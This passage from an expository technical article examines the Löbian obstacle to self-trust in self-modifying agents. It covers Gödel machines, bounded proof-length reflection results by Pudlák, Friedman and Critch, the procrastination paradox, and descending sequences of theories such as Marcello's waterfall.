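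For Fallenstein and Soares, the same comparison is a source of trouble. Their argument runs roughly as follows, with T as the machine's theory.

1. To approve a rewrite, the machine must prove that it is worth more than staying unchanged.
2. It therefore has to prove that staying unchanged is worth less than a certain amount.
3. What the unchanged machine will do depends on which proofs its searcher finds in T.
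4. If T were inconsistent, every target theorem would have a proof. The searcher might happen upon one for the best possible program, and the machine would run that program.
5. T cannot prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot rule this out.

For example, suppose the machine has 100 days left. Its present program earns 0.5 a day, and the best possible program would earn 1 a day. The searcher finds a program that will earn 0.8 a day for the rest of the machine's life, so switching to it is worth 80. If the unchanged machine would never find anything better, staying is worth 50. But the machine cannot rule out that tomorrow's self will find a faulty proof that recommends the best program, switch to it, and earn 0.5 + 99 = 99.5 in total. It therefore cannot prove that switching now is an improvement.

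In the register example, the agent could not rule out that an inconsistent later self would do something disastrous, whereas the Gödel machine cannot rule out that an inconsistent later self would do extremely well.

### Rewrites the machine can still approve

One of Schmidhuber's own examples shows that Fallenstein and Soares go too far in concluding that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its default. In the example, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing.

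Suppose again that 100 days remain, that pressing the lever earns 1 a day, and that the set-up phase will last at least one more day. Switching to a program that presses the lever is worth 100. Staying unchanged is worth at most 99, whatever the searcher finds, because the machine loses at least one day. T can prove this without the assumption that T is consistent, so the machine can approve the rewrite.

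The argument therefore blocks only those rewrites that the machine could, with luck, match or beat by staying unchanged. It does not block a rewrite that presses the lever, because the machine can prove that nothing earns more. In complicated environments, a machine will rarely know that a program is close to the best possible, so it may have to pass up large improvements.

Because the machine's life is finite in the numerical example, T could work through the search step by step to settle whether the searcher will find a proof for the best program within 100 days. But the machine would then have to do 100 days of searching before it could approve the first rewrite, and repeat the search for every input it might receive in the meantime.

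Schmidhuber offers a relaxed target theorem, in which the new program only has to be at least as good as staying unchanged. This would let the machine switch to an exact copy of itself, but not to the program worth 80, because the machine cannot rule out that staying unchanged is worth 99.5.

A different default would help more. In Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier design, the default may be to do nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, the machine can easily prove that a program worth 80 is better. But it could also prove this of a program worth 10, and might adopt that one if the searcher found it first. The designer has to choose between a default that the machine can easily beat and Schmidhuber's guarantee that waiting would not have been better.

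### Replacing the proof searcher

Schmidhuber expects the machine will often keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of its searcher. He suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time needed to install the change.

A comment on *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* quotes a passage in which Fallenstein and Soares consider a Gödel machine that would by default become G, another Gödel machine with the same searcher. To become G′ instead, which has a slightly modified searcher, the machine must prove that G′ will earn at least as much as G. The natural argument is that G′ will also rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. But this argument works only if the machine can establish that what G′ proves is true.

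A faster searcher lets the machine find and run new programs sooner. This helps if the programs are good, but if T is inconsistent, some of them may be harmful, and running those sooner gives them more time to do harm. To prove that the speed-up is worthwhile, the machine would in general have to rule out harmful programs, which again requires it to trust T.

Yudkowsky (2004) had already raised a version of this objection in a mailing list message, *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*. He argued that before a Gödel machine could switch to a new proof verifier, it would have to prove that if the verifier accepts P, then P is true. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had replied that the machine only has to prove that if the new verifier accepts P, then either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted P too.

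Goertzel's condition ensures that the new verifier is no less reliable than the old one. It resembles the condition that Milawa imposes on new proof checkers, and a machine can often prove it without trusting T. Such a comparison is enough for some rewrites. If the new verifier accepts the same proofs at the same moments but uses less electricity, the machine can match the two versions step by step in T and prove that the new one earns more. But if the new verifier is faster, the two versions run different programs at different times, and the machine has to prove something about the value of those programs.

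The fifth version of Schmidhuber's paper, from 2006, predates Fallenstein and Soares's argument, but its list of frequently asked questions includes a related one about what prevents later self-changes from being destructive. Schmidhuber answers that the machine makes its first change only if that change is provably useful for all the later changes it leads to, so that "all meta-levels are automatically collapsed into one". He is right about what a proof of the target theorem would establish, but he doesn't explain how the machine could find one. If the new program will keep rewriting itself on the basis of proofs in T, the proof has to cover changes whose justifications nobody has found yet.

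Schmidhuber accepts that Gödel's theorem limits the machine, which has to ignore rewrites it cannot prove useful. He thinks this should not worry us, because people are not much better off when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. But people are better off in Löbian cases, because a person who believes T is sound can conclude that the faster searcher will run only good programs.

Schmidhuber also describes a version for unreliable hardware, in which the machine proves statements about probabilities. He notes that this avoids some consistency problems, since an unlikely observation does not contradict a prediction that was less than certain. But the machine would still act on theorems of T, and "if T proves that the new program probably earns more, then it probably earns more" is another instance of the soundness schema.

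A stack of theories would remove only part of the difficulty. A machine that reasons in T1 could trust a new program that reasons in T0, but if it made no change, it would keep reasoning in T1. Because it could not prove that T1 is consistent, it could not rule out that its unchanged code would find the best program by luck, through a faulty proof. If the unchanged code also used a clock to switch to T0 the next day, the machine could use T1 to rule out faulty proofs whether or not it adopted the new program. It would then have to show that the unchanged code would not find a better program by a correct proof.

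## When future proofs have a length limit

So far, the agent's later self could act on any proof in T, however long. A real machine can only consider proofs up to some length. If Tuesday's self never considers proofs of more than n symbols, Monday's self only has to trust proofs up to that length, which Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. But the length of the proof Monday's self needs in order to approve Tuesday's self depends on n.

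Let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols.

### Checking every candidate

For each fixed n and φ, T proves □ₙφ → φ. The argument for a single specified proof also works for the finite list of strings of at most n symbols. If one of these strings proves φ, then T proves φ; otherwise, T can refute □ₙφ by checking them all. The implication follows in either case.

The list of strings with at most n symbols is very long even when n is small. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are about 1.1 × 10²⁰ strings of at most 20 symbols, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,500 years to check them all. Twenty symbols is only enough for about four equations like 2+2=4. With a limit of 30 symbols, the same computer would need more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

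An agent that checked every proof within the length limit would already have found any proof of φ that its future self could find, so it would have no reason to defer to that self. Bounded trust is useful only if the agent's theory T has a shorter way to prove that φ holds if such a proof exists.

### How long the shortest proof is

Logicians have mostly studied the case where φ is 0 = 1. Here □ₙφ → φ means that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, written Con(n). In 1979, Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound on the length of proofs of Con(n) in T and asked whether their length could be polynomial in n. Pudlák (2016) reviews the answer in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. His theorem covers consistent theories that contain a certain weak theory of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can recognise in polynomial time.

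- Lower bound: for each such T there is some ε > 0 such that every proof of Con(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols.
- Upper bound: if T also has finitely many axioms and is sequential, which roughly means that it can code any finite sequence of the objects it describes, then T has proofs of Con(n) whose length is polynomial in n.

Pudlák also proved the polynomial upper bound for Peano arithmetic and ZF set theory, which have infinitely many axioms. The bound holds for them because their axioms follow schemas of a suitable form.

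The bounds are closer together if proofs may also use a rule that introduces a name for an object once its existence has been proved. The lower bound is then a constant times n/(log n)², and for sequential theories with finitely many axioms, the upper bound is a constant times n.

Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, explains how T avoids the long list. T can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all formulas at once. The length of a proof limits the complexity of its formulas, so one such definition covers every formula in a proof of up to n symbols. T then proves, one length at a time from 0 to n, that every line in a proof of that length is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it can't be one of those lines.

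Monday's self can produce this argument without searching for it. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can write out the proof of Con(n) in time polynomial in n. If Tuesday's self searches through every string of up to n symbols, the number of steps is exponential in n. Monday's self could therefore approve the search in much less time than Tuesday's self would take to carry it out.

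The lower bound comes from a bounded version of Gödel's argument, and Friedman (2017) gives a short derivation in *Goedel's Second*. Given a proof of j symbols, T can prove that such a proof exists. Let h(j) be the maximum number of symbols this takes. Let A be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "A has no proof of at most j symbols".

1. Suppose A had a proof of at most j symbols. T could prove in h(j) symbols that it has one, and could also prove from A that it has none. T would then have a contradiction of about h(j) symbols.
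2. T can carry out step 1 in a very short proof. So T cheaply proves "if T has no contradiction of about h(j) symbols, then A".
3. If T could also prove in fewer than about j symbols that it has no such contradiction, it would have a proof of A of at most j symbols. By step 1, T would be inconsistent.

A proof that rules out contradictions of up to h(j) symbols must therefore be at least about j symbols long. If h(j) were j², ruling out contradictions of up to n symbols would take at least about √n symbols. Friedman assumed in 1979 that h(j) was j², but by 2017 he thought it was much closer to j, perhaps j times a logarithmic factor.

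### Short contradictions and short proofs of false claims

For the two registers, bounded consistency is enough. Suppose each register holds at most three digits, and T can refute any wrong pair in 500 symbols. If Tuesday's self found an n-symbol proof that a wrong pair, such as 3 and 5, was right, adding the refutation would produce a contradiction of about n + 500 symbols. Monday's self can therefore rule out wrong pairs by proving that T has no contradiction of that length or shorter.

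A rule that must keep the water below the top of the dam on every future day is different. Suppose T had a 1,000-symbol proof that the rule is safe, but the rule would first fail on day 10¹⁰⁰. T could refute the safety claim by calculating the river's level day by day until the failure, but that would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A short proof of a false claim therefore need not lead to a short contradiction.

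For the dam, Monday's self needs bounded soundness, □ₙφ → φ, for the claim φ that Tuesday's self will act on. Pudlák treats bounded soundness separately, as a "finite reflection principle", and bounded consistency is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. He states his upper bound only for consistency, but his proof shows that every line of a short proof is true. This suggests that the same method should also prove □ₙφ → φ, with a proof length polynomial in n and the length of φ.

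### Critch's bounded Löb theorem

These proofs get longer as n grows. A designer might hope for a single argument that covers every limit. The agent could then approve a particular limit k just by filling in the number, which takes about log k symbols.

Andrew Critch proved a theorem that restricts such arguments, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The journal version is Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*. He measures proofs in characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that sets the length limit for each k. Suppose T proves, in one proof for all k beyond some point,

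□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

If f grows fast enough, then T proves p(k) for all k beyond some point, which may be later.

The growth condition uses a "proof expansion function" E, which plays the same role as Friedman's h. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed E(c · log k). If E is a polynomial, f(k) = k grows fast enough.

The proof uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). It also uses a sentence L(k) that T proves equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

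1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. T can prove in E(g(k)) characters that this proof exists. Joining the two gives a proof of p(k), which fits within f(k) characters if k is large.
2. By the assumption, p(k) follows. So if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is L(k) itself.
3. Steps 1 and 2 prove L(k) for all large k at once. A proof of any particular L(k) only has to fill in k, so its length is about a constant times log k. For large k this is less than g(k).
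4. So L(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and by step 2, p(k) holds.

For example, let p(k) be "this gate rule keeps the water below the top for the next k days". Suppose T had a single proof that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. By Critch's theorem, T would also prove p(k) for all large k, and so prove that the rule works forever. If the rule will fail one day, a sound T can't have that single proof.

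T can still prove the conditional for each k separately. But once k is past the day of the failure, T can refute p(k), so the conditional is equivalent to the claim that p(k) has no proof of at most k characters. The lower bound for Con(n) implies that any proof of this claim has length at least some fixed positive power of k, which is much more than log k for large k.

The theorem can also be used to prove that some programs cooperate. FairBotₖ is a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate with it. When it meets a copy of itself, its code guarantees that it cooperates if a short enough proof of cooperation exists. This holds for every k, so the theorem implies that two copies cooperate when k is large. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that people had told him to expect this of bounded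 agents, but he was "a little suspicious" because he had never seen a satisfactory proof.

### Two days with explicit budgets

Suppose Monday's self can write a proof of at most 1,000,000 symbols before it must decide whether to seal the registers. Describing the hardware and Tuesday's program takes 100,000 symbols, which leaves 900,000 to show that Tuesday's search is safe. How long a proof may Tuesday's self use?

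| Symbols needed to approve a limit of n | Longest limit Monday can approve |
|---|---|
| One for each candidate string, with ten symbols in the alphabet | 5 |
| n² | 948 |
| 3n | 300,000 |
| n/(log₂ n)² | about 786 million |

These formulas are only illustrations, since the theorems do not give the constants for an actual theory. The first is a generous estimate for the method of checking every candidate, but it still leaves Tuesday's self too little room to write "2+6=8 and 2×6=12". The second and third show the kind of extra proof length that the upper bounds allow. The fourth has the form of the lower bound, and nobody has shown that proofs this short exist.

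Now suppose Tuesday's self may also leave the registers open for Wednesday's self. If approving a limit of n takes 3n symbols, Tuesday's self, which has 300,000 symbols and uses 100,000 of them on the description, can approve a limit of about 66,000 for Wednesday's self. That is too few symbols for Wednesday's self to write the description it would need to defer again. With the fourth formula, Wednesday's limit could be more than a trillion.

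This second deferral also requires bounded soundness. Tuesday's self would act on a proof that leaving the registers open is safe. If that claim is false, a short calculation can't refute it, because the calculation would have to follow Wednesday's search.

### Must the budgets shrink?

An unchanged successor has the same proof length limit as the agent. To approve one, the agent must prove within n symbols that it can trust proofs of up to n symbols. In the example, where n is 1,000,000, a proof of length 3n would take 3,000,000 symbols and exceed the limit. With the fourth formula, the proof would take only about 2,500 symbols.

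Pudlák's theorems don't settle whether each day's limit on proof length must be smaller than the last. It is proven that T can approve any fixed limit n if it is allowed a long enough proof. Both of Pudlák's lower bounds allow that proof to be shorter than n, so they restrict how much longer tomorrow's search can be than today's, but they don't show that it must be shorter. If the constant in his linear upper bound is above 1, that bound would let the limits fall by a constant factor each day, but another method of proof might do better. The claim that the limits must shrink is therefore only a guess about the constants.

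Exact figures are hard to find. Friedman wrote that the status of "hard numbers" for formal systems close to mathematical practice was unclear. In 2018 Timothy Chow asked on the same mailing list for good bounds on the length of a proof that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction shorter than 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Urquhart (2018) replied in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* by citing the n/(log n)² bound, which does not specify the constant.

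The reflection rule would let the agent approve with a much shorter proof. Pudlák shows that the proof by cases of "Con(n) is provable", given earlier for a limit of 10¹⁰⁰, takes only about log n symbols. An agent with the rule could then conclude Con(n) immediately. But this works only if Tuesday's self searches without the rule. If Tuesday's self can use it too, a short proof can replace an enormous ordinary one, and Con(n) no longer covers every proof it might find.

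The length of the proof Monday's self needs also depends on Tuesday's theory. If Monday's theory proves that Tuesday's theory is consistent, as in the finite stack, then proving that Tuesday's theory has no contradiction of up to n symbols again takes only about log n symbols. If Tuesday's self has learned new axioms, approving it may take a far longer proof. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T′ proves that T is consistent, then no polynomial in n bounds the length of T's proofs that T′ has no contradiction of up to n symbols. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), such a result would mean that someone who accepts only the weaker theory could rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof they would have to check. The length limit on future proofs would then have to shrink sharply whenever an agent deferred to a self with a theory that much stronger. Proving the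 conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, so Pudlák expects it to be extremely difficult.

Not every new axiom would require proofs this long. Pudlák reports an unpublished result by Pavel Hrubeš that for any sequential theory with finitely many axioms, there is a true statement that the theory cannot prove, but if the statement is added as an axiom, the original theory can still prove the bounded consistency of the enlarged theory with proofs of polynomial length.

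## When self-trust lets an agent postpone forever

In the two-register example, the agent lost half of what it could have had because it couldn't trust its later self. An agent that trusts its later self completely can lose everything by putting off its goal forever. This failure is called the procrastination paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares compare it to a person who always plans to do a piece of work later.

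### The button

An agent wants to press a button at some time and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces an identical situation the next day. This agent has a reachability goal, which requires that something good happen at some time, whereas the dam agent had a safety goal, which requires that something bad never happen.

The agent waits if it can prove that it will press the button later, and otherwise presses it now. On Monday it can reason as follows.

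1. Suppose the agent waits on Monday.
2. On Tuesday it will follow the same rule. So it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press on a later day.
3. If it presses on Tuesday, it meets the goal.
4. If it has a proof that it will press on a later day, then it will. **This step trusts Tuesday's reasoning.**
5. In both cases the agent presses the button at some time, so it may wait on Monday.

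On Tuesday the agent is in the same situation, so it reasons the same way and waits again. It does this every day and never presses the button, although every day it concludes that it will.

The mistake is hard to see on any single day. Monday's conclusion is true if Tuesday's is, Tuesday's is true if Wednesday's is, and so on, but none is true independently of the next. The argument is like a proof by induction with no base case.

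The finite stack of theories does supply a base case. With the clock that takes the agent from T7 on day 0 down to T0 on day 7, each self through day 6 can trust the next one, so it waits. If the agent keeps using T0 after that, the self on day 7 can't trust the next one, so it presses the button. The earlier selves were therefore right that a later self would press it.

### The formal version

Fallenstein and Soares restate the argument for their suggester-verifier agent, with pressing as the fallback. The values are

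EU(press) = 1

EU(wait) = EU(c),

where c is whatever the agent's own program will choose at the next step. To wait, the agent must prove that EU(wait) ≥ EU(press), so that waiting is worth at least 1. Suppose its theory T contains the soundness schema for T itself.

1. By the agent's code, either c is the fallback or T proves EU(c) ≥ EU(press).
2. If c is the fallback, then c is "press" and EU(c) = 1.
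3. If T proves EU(c) ≥ EU(press), then by the soundness schema EU(c) ≥ EU(press), which is 1.
4. So EU(c) ≥ 1 in both cases, and waiting is worth at least 1.

If the suggester proposes waiting and supplies this proof, the agent waits. But then c is also "wait", so the second equation reduces to EU(wait) = EU(wait), which is true whatever waiting is worth.

We can remove this gap by defining the value of waiting directly as 1 if the agent presses on some later day and 0 if it never does. Once the agent has waited, T can retrace the run of the agent's program and prove that it chooses to wait. The agent runs the same program on the same input every day, so T also proves that the agent never presses and that waiting is worth 0. T has already proved that waiting is worth at least 1, so T is inconsistent. Löb's theorem already implied that T is inconsistent, but the button example shows a specific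 contradiction that T proves.

### Why an agent using ordinary set theory presses

Now suppose that T is the set theory ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it doesn't prove its own soundness schema, so line 3 fails. Without another proof that waiting is good enough, the agent takes its fallback and presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from postponing forever. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

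A cleverer suggester wouldn't change this result. If it found any proof in ZFC that waiting is worth at least 1, the agent would wait every day. ZFC would then prove, by tracing the agent's program, that the agent never presses. This would contradict the first proof, making ZFC inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent presses on the first day, whichever suggester it uses.

Waiting for one day would have done no harm, because the same program would have run on Tuesday, found no acceptable proof and pressed the button. ZFC can prove this by retracing the program's run, including the suggester's failed search. But the suggester can never return that proof on Monday, because the agent would then wait on Tuesday too, making the proof's conclusion false.

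The agent loses nothing by being cautious here, because pressing on Monday is as good as pressing on any other day. But it cannot tell that refusing to rely on unseen proofs is harmless here and harmful in the register example.

The protection also depends on the fallback. Suppose the agent waits by default and may press only after proving that pressing is strictly better, as in the target theorem of a Gödel machine. If it found such a proof, it would press, and tracing the program's steps would give a proof in T that it would also press tomorrow. Waiting would then be worth 1 as well, which contradicts the original proof. So if T is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof and waits forever, even though it places no trust in its later self. The argument assumes that every day repeats the last, whereas a real Gödel machine would continue its search from where it stopped.

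If the agent only has to prove that pressing is at least as good as waiting, it can do so easily, because no outcome is worth more than 1. It will then press if the suggester proposes pressing.

### What the paradox adds to Löb's theorem

A theory that asserts its own soundness is inconsistent, so it can justify any action, including waiting. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument about the button requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, not a formal theory. It can therefore cause trouble even for an agent that has found a consistent way to trust its later self. They report that versions of the argument had already exposed problems in two different attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle, one of which used probabilities instead of proofs.

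The other attempt used an infinite sequence of theories T0, T1, T2, …, in which each theory proves that the next one is sound. The agent moves to the next theory in the sequence each day. No theory asserts its own soundness, so Löb's theorem doesn't immediately make the theories inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a consistent sequence of this kind, known as Marcello's waterfall. However, Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) that the waterfall's theories are unsound, meaning they prove some false statements. According to *Vingean reflection*, an agent using the waterfall is subject to the paradox because it trusts itself.

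The button example shows what kind of false statement the theories prove. In this example, the agent reasons in T0 on day 0, T1 on day 1, and so on.

1. On day 0, the agent proves in T0 that tomorrow's self will either press or have a proof in T1 that it will press later.
2. T0 proves that T1 is sound, so the agent concludes that it will press on some day, and it waits.
3. Each later self reasons the same way about the next theory, and also waits.
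4. For any particular day, T0 can retrace the agent's program and prove that the agent doesn't press on that day.

T0 therefore proves "the agent presses on some day", but also "not on day 0", "not on day 1", "not on day 2" and so on. These statements can't all be true, but T0 can prove all of them without proving a contradiction, because any finite number of them leaves a later day on which the agent might press. To get a contradiction, T0 would have to prove the single statement that the agent waits on every day. When the agent's code and theory never changed, one computation settled what it would do on every day. Here the theory is different each day, so each day needs its own computation, and T0 cannot prove the single statement if it is consistent.

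*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a brief technical note from a MIRI workshop, presents a general theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which Yudkowsky calls the Procrastination Theorem. It applies to any infinite sequence of theories that a formula of arithmetic can describe, which includes every sequence that a program could generate. If each theory extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers. In such a model, the agent can press the button on a day that comes after every ordinary day.

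A consistent theory can still lead an agent to rely on an event that never happens, so a designer who wants the agent to trust its successors indefinitely has to check for more than consistency.

### Testing a deadline

The reasoning that leads the agent to wait is already faulty on the first day, so the paradox matters even though no machine will run for infinitely many days. A person can see immediately that the agent has to press on some definite day, and that this reasoning will never lead it to do so. The paradox is useful for testing whether a method of self-trust has the same fault.

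Still, small changes to the goal can stop the argument, but not if the agent's theory is inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves that waiting is best under any goal. For an agent with a sound way of trusting its later selves, each change works differently.

The simplest fix is a deadline. Suppose the agent must press the button by day 30. On day 30 it can prove that waiting is worth 0, so it presses. It can therefore wait safely on day 29 and on every earlier day. The deadline supplies the missing base case, as the bottom of the finite stack did. The agent may wait until day 30, but it doesn't care about the delay.

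The deadline has to be part of the goal. If the goal is to press the button at some point and the agent only plans to press it by day 30, it may change its plan whenever it proves that it will press later. On day 30 it faces the original choice again, and the same argument lets it postpone the deadline.

A moving deadline can also stop the argument if it is part of the goal. Suppose that each day the agent wants to press within the next five days. To wait on day 0, it must prove that it will press by day 5. But if tomorrow's self waits, its proof will guarantee only that it presses by day 6, so today's self lacks the guarantee it needs even if it trusts tomorrow's self completely.

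### Discounting later rewards

Now suppose there is no deadline, but pressing on day t is worth 0.9ᵗ. Pressing today is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.9. The agent can prove this without knowing what its later self will do, so it presses immediately. In the original argument, the agent could use its trust in tomorrow's self to prove that waiting was as good as pressing. With discounting, it can use that trust to prove only that waiting is worth at least 0.9, which doesn't justify waiting.

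Discounting also lets a finite calculation show that a long enough delay is worse than pressing immediately. In a variant of their model, Fallenstein and Soares give each time step a weight and a utility between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to a finite total. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent earns a utility of 1 on the day it presses and 0 on all other days. Pressing on day 0 earns 1/2. If the agent still hasn't pressed by the end of day 1, the remaining weights add up to only 1/4, so it can no longer earn as much as it would have by pressing on day 0.

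Without discounting, no finite number of days can refute the claim that the agent will press the button eventually. If the agent discounts future rewards, a calculation covering finitely many days is enough to refute a false claim that waiting is at least as good as pressing now. This claim therefore has the same form as a safety goal, which makes it easier to construct theories that support continuing self-trust.

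Discounting works only if the reward doesn't grow too fast. Suppose the value of pressing rises by 20 per cent a day and is discounted by 10 per cent a day. The discounted value then rises by 8 per cent a day, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so an agent that always waits for the larger reward will never press. In the original paradox every day was equally good, but here each day is better than the one before, so even an agent that could predict all its later choices couldn't choose a best day. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by capping the utility at each step.

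### Preferring to act now

The original argument shows only that waiting is no worse than pressing. A designer can therefore prevent postponement by adding a small penalty for delay. If each day of delay subtracts 0.01, waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses today. An accurate description of the hardware can have the same effect. If the machine has a one in a thousand chance of breaking permanently each night, waiting is worth at most 0.999.

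A small preference for pressing sooner won't stop the agent from waiting when delay brings a larger benefit. Suppose the agent can use each day to prepare, so that pressing is worth 0.5 on day 0, 0.75 on day 1, and 0.875 on day 2, with the gap to 1 halving each day. Without a penalty for delay, there is again no best day. With a penalty of 0.01 a day, waiting from day 4 to day 5 adds about 0.016 before the penalty, but waiting from day 5 to day 6 adds only about 0.008. The best plan is to press on day 5, for a total of about 0.93.

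An agent that trusts its later selves can leave the timing to them and still get 0.93 by pressing on day 5. The agent using ZFC can get the same if it works out the best day now and commits to it. But if it has to leave the timing to its later reasoning, the Löbian obstacle can make it press on day 0 and get only 0.5.

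## Theories that let self-trust continue indefinitely

An agent with a finite stack of theories can trust its future reasoning only until its clock reaches the last theory. Marcello's waterfall removes this limit with an endless sequence of theories T0, T1, T2, …, each of which trusts the next, but it leads the agent to postpone pressing its button. In another such sequence, no theory proves anything false. A third construction lets self-trust continue indefinitely with a single theory.

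### Why the plain sequence fails

The simplest attempt gives Tₙ the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) and every statement of the form

if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

Exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, although it looks circular because the axioms of T0 mention T1, whose axioms mention T2, and so on without end. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof of this by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. But every theory in the sequence is inconsistent. To see why, let A be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

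1. Suppose PA proves A.
2. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves A. In particular, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, from its axiom for the case where φ is 0 = 1.
4. So every Tₙ proves a contradiction, and A is true.

PA can carry out these steps itself, so it proves "if PA proves A, then A". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A. The supposition in line 1 is therefore correct, and every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

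None of these theories asserts its own soundness. The problem comes from line 3, where PA proves for all n at once that each theory trusts the next. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the general result that if a program can list a sequence of theories containing PA, and PA proves that each of them proves the next consistent, then the theories can't all be consistent.

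Replacing provability with truth doesn't help. Logicians usually avoid the liar paradox with a hierarchy of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences that use lower ones. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers reversing the hierarchy, so that each predicate applies to sentences that use higher ones. The post compares this to Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences in which each sentence is "all later sentences are untrue". It also notes that the reversed hierarchy would yield the plain sequence of theories, which is inconsistent.

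### A condition that might run out

Herreshoff's repair makes each theory's trust conditional. Tₙ now consists of PA and every statement of the form

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

On day 5, the agent checks whether the number 5 codes a contradiction in ZFC. It doesn't, and T5 can prove this by a finite calculation, so the agent can trust T6 completely. If ZFC is consistent, the daily check never finds a contradiction. But PA can't prove that it never will, since that would prove ZFC consistent. PA therefore can't establish line 3 for all n at once, and the argument against the plain sequence fails.

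The repaired theories are consistent if ZFC is. The proof starts with an argument that ZFC itself can carry out.

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it.
2. The condition in Tₙ is false, so its extra axioms have no effect and Tₙ proves only what PA proves.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA plus trust in PA, Tₙ₋₂ is PA plus trust in Tₙ₋₁, and so on up to T0. This is a finite stack built on PA, and ZFC proves that all such stacks are consistent.
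4. So if ZFC is inconsistent, T0 is consistent.

Suppose T0 were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove that T0 is inconsistent, and by line 4 it could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC can do this only if ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T0 is too. T1 must then also be consistent, because T0 proves that T1 is consistent, and if T1 were inconsistent, T0 could prove that as well and would be inconsistent itself. The same reasoning applies to T2 and every later theory.

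Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, studied such a sequence 25 years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft. Łełyk and Walsh give a version of this proof for it. Visser contrasts it with ascending hierarchies, such as the finite stack, where someone accepts a theory, reflects that it is sound, and adds that as an axiom. Descending hierarchies, he writes, "rest on presumption". The soundness of T1 is part of T0 from the start, and there is no first theory from which the trust was built up.

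### The agent's false belief

The drawback of Herreshoff's repair is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent. To see this, let Tₙ′ be Tₙ plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent.

1. In Tₙ′ the condition holds for every n, so Tₙ′ trusts whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves.
2. If Tₙ₊₁ proved that ZFC is inconsistent, this would be true, contrary to the further axiom. So Tₙ′ proves that Tₙ₊₁ doesn't prove it.
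3. Adding the further axiom to Tₙ₊₁ therefore causes no contradiction. In other words, Tₙ′ proves that Tₙ₊₁′ is consistent.

PA can verify these steps for all n at once, so the argument against the plain sequence applies, and every Tₙ′ is inconsistent. Since adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent makes Tₙ inconsistent, Tₙ must already refute that axiom.

An agent using this sequence therefore believes that the check will fail on some future day, and that its self on that day will have no successor it can trust. The agent runs the check every day, and if ZFC is consistent, the check never fails.

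The belief can also lead to bad decisions about the dam. Suppose someone offers the dam agent a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and opens the gates when it finds one. The agent can prove in T0 that the program will eventually open them. If its goal is for the gates to open at some time, it may install the program and do nothing more, and the gates will stay shut forever.

A designer can't avoid this by replacing ZFC in the condition with a weaker theory such as PA. The agent would then prove that PA is inconsistent, but because it trusts T1, which contains PA, it would also prove that PA is consistent.

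The agent reasons in a different theory each day, T0 today and T1 tomorrow. T0 proves everything that T1 proves, and also that T1 is consistent, which T1 can't prove. The agent can therefore trust tomorrow's self, but it can't trust a copy of itself running today, because both reason in T0. If the designer set the copy's clock a day ahead, the copy would reason in T1, so the agent could trust it, but the copy couldn't trust the agent.

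### Trusting the next theory only to be consistent

Fallenstein's sequence avoids the false belief by asking for less trust. In this version, Tₙ has only one axiom beyond PA:

if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

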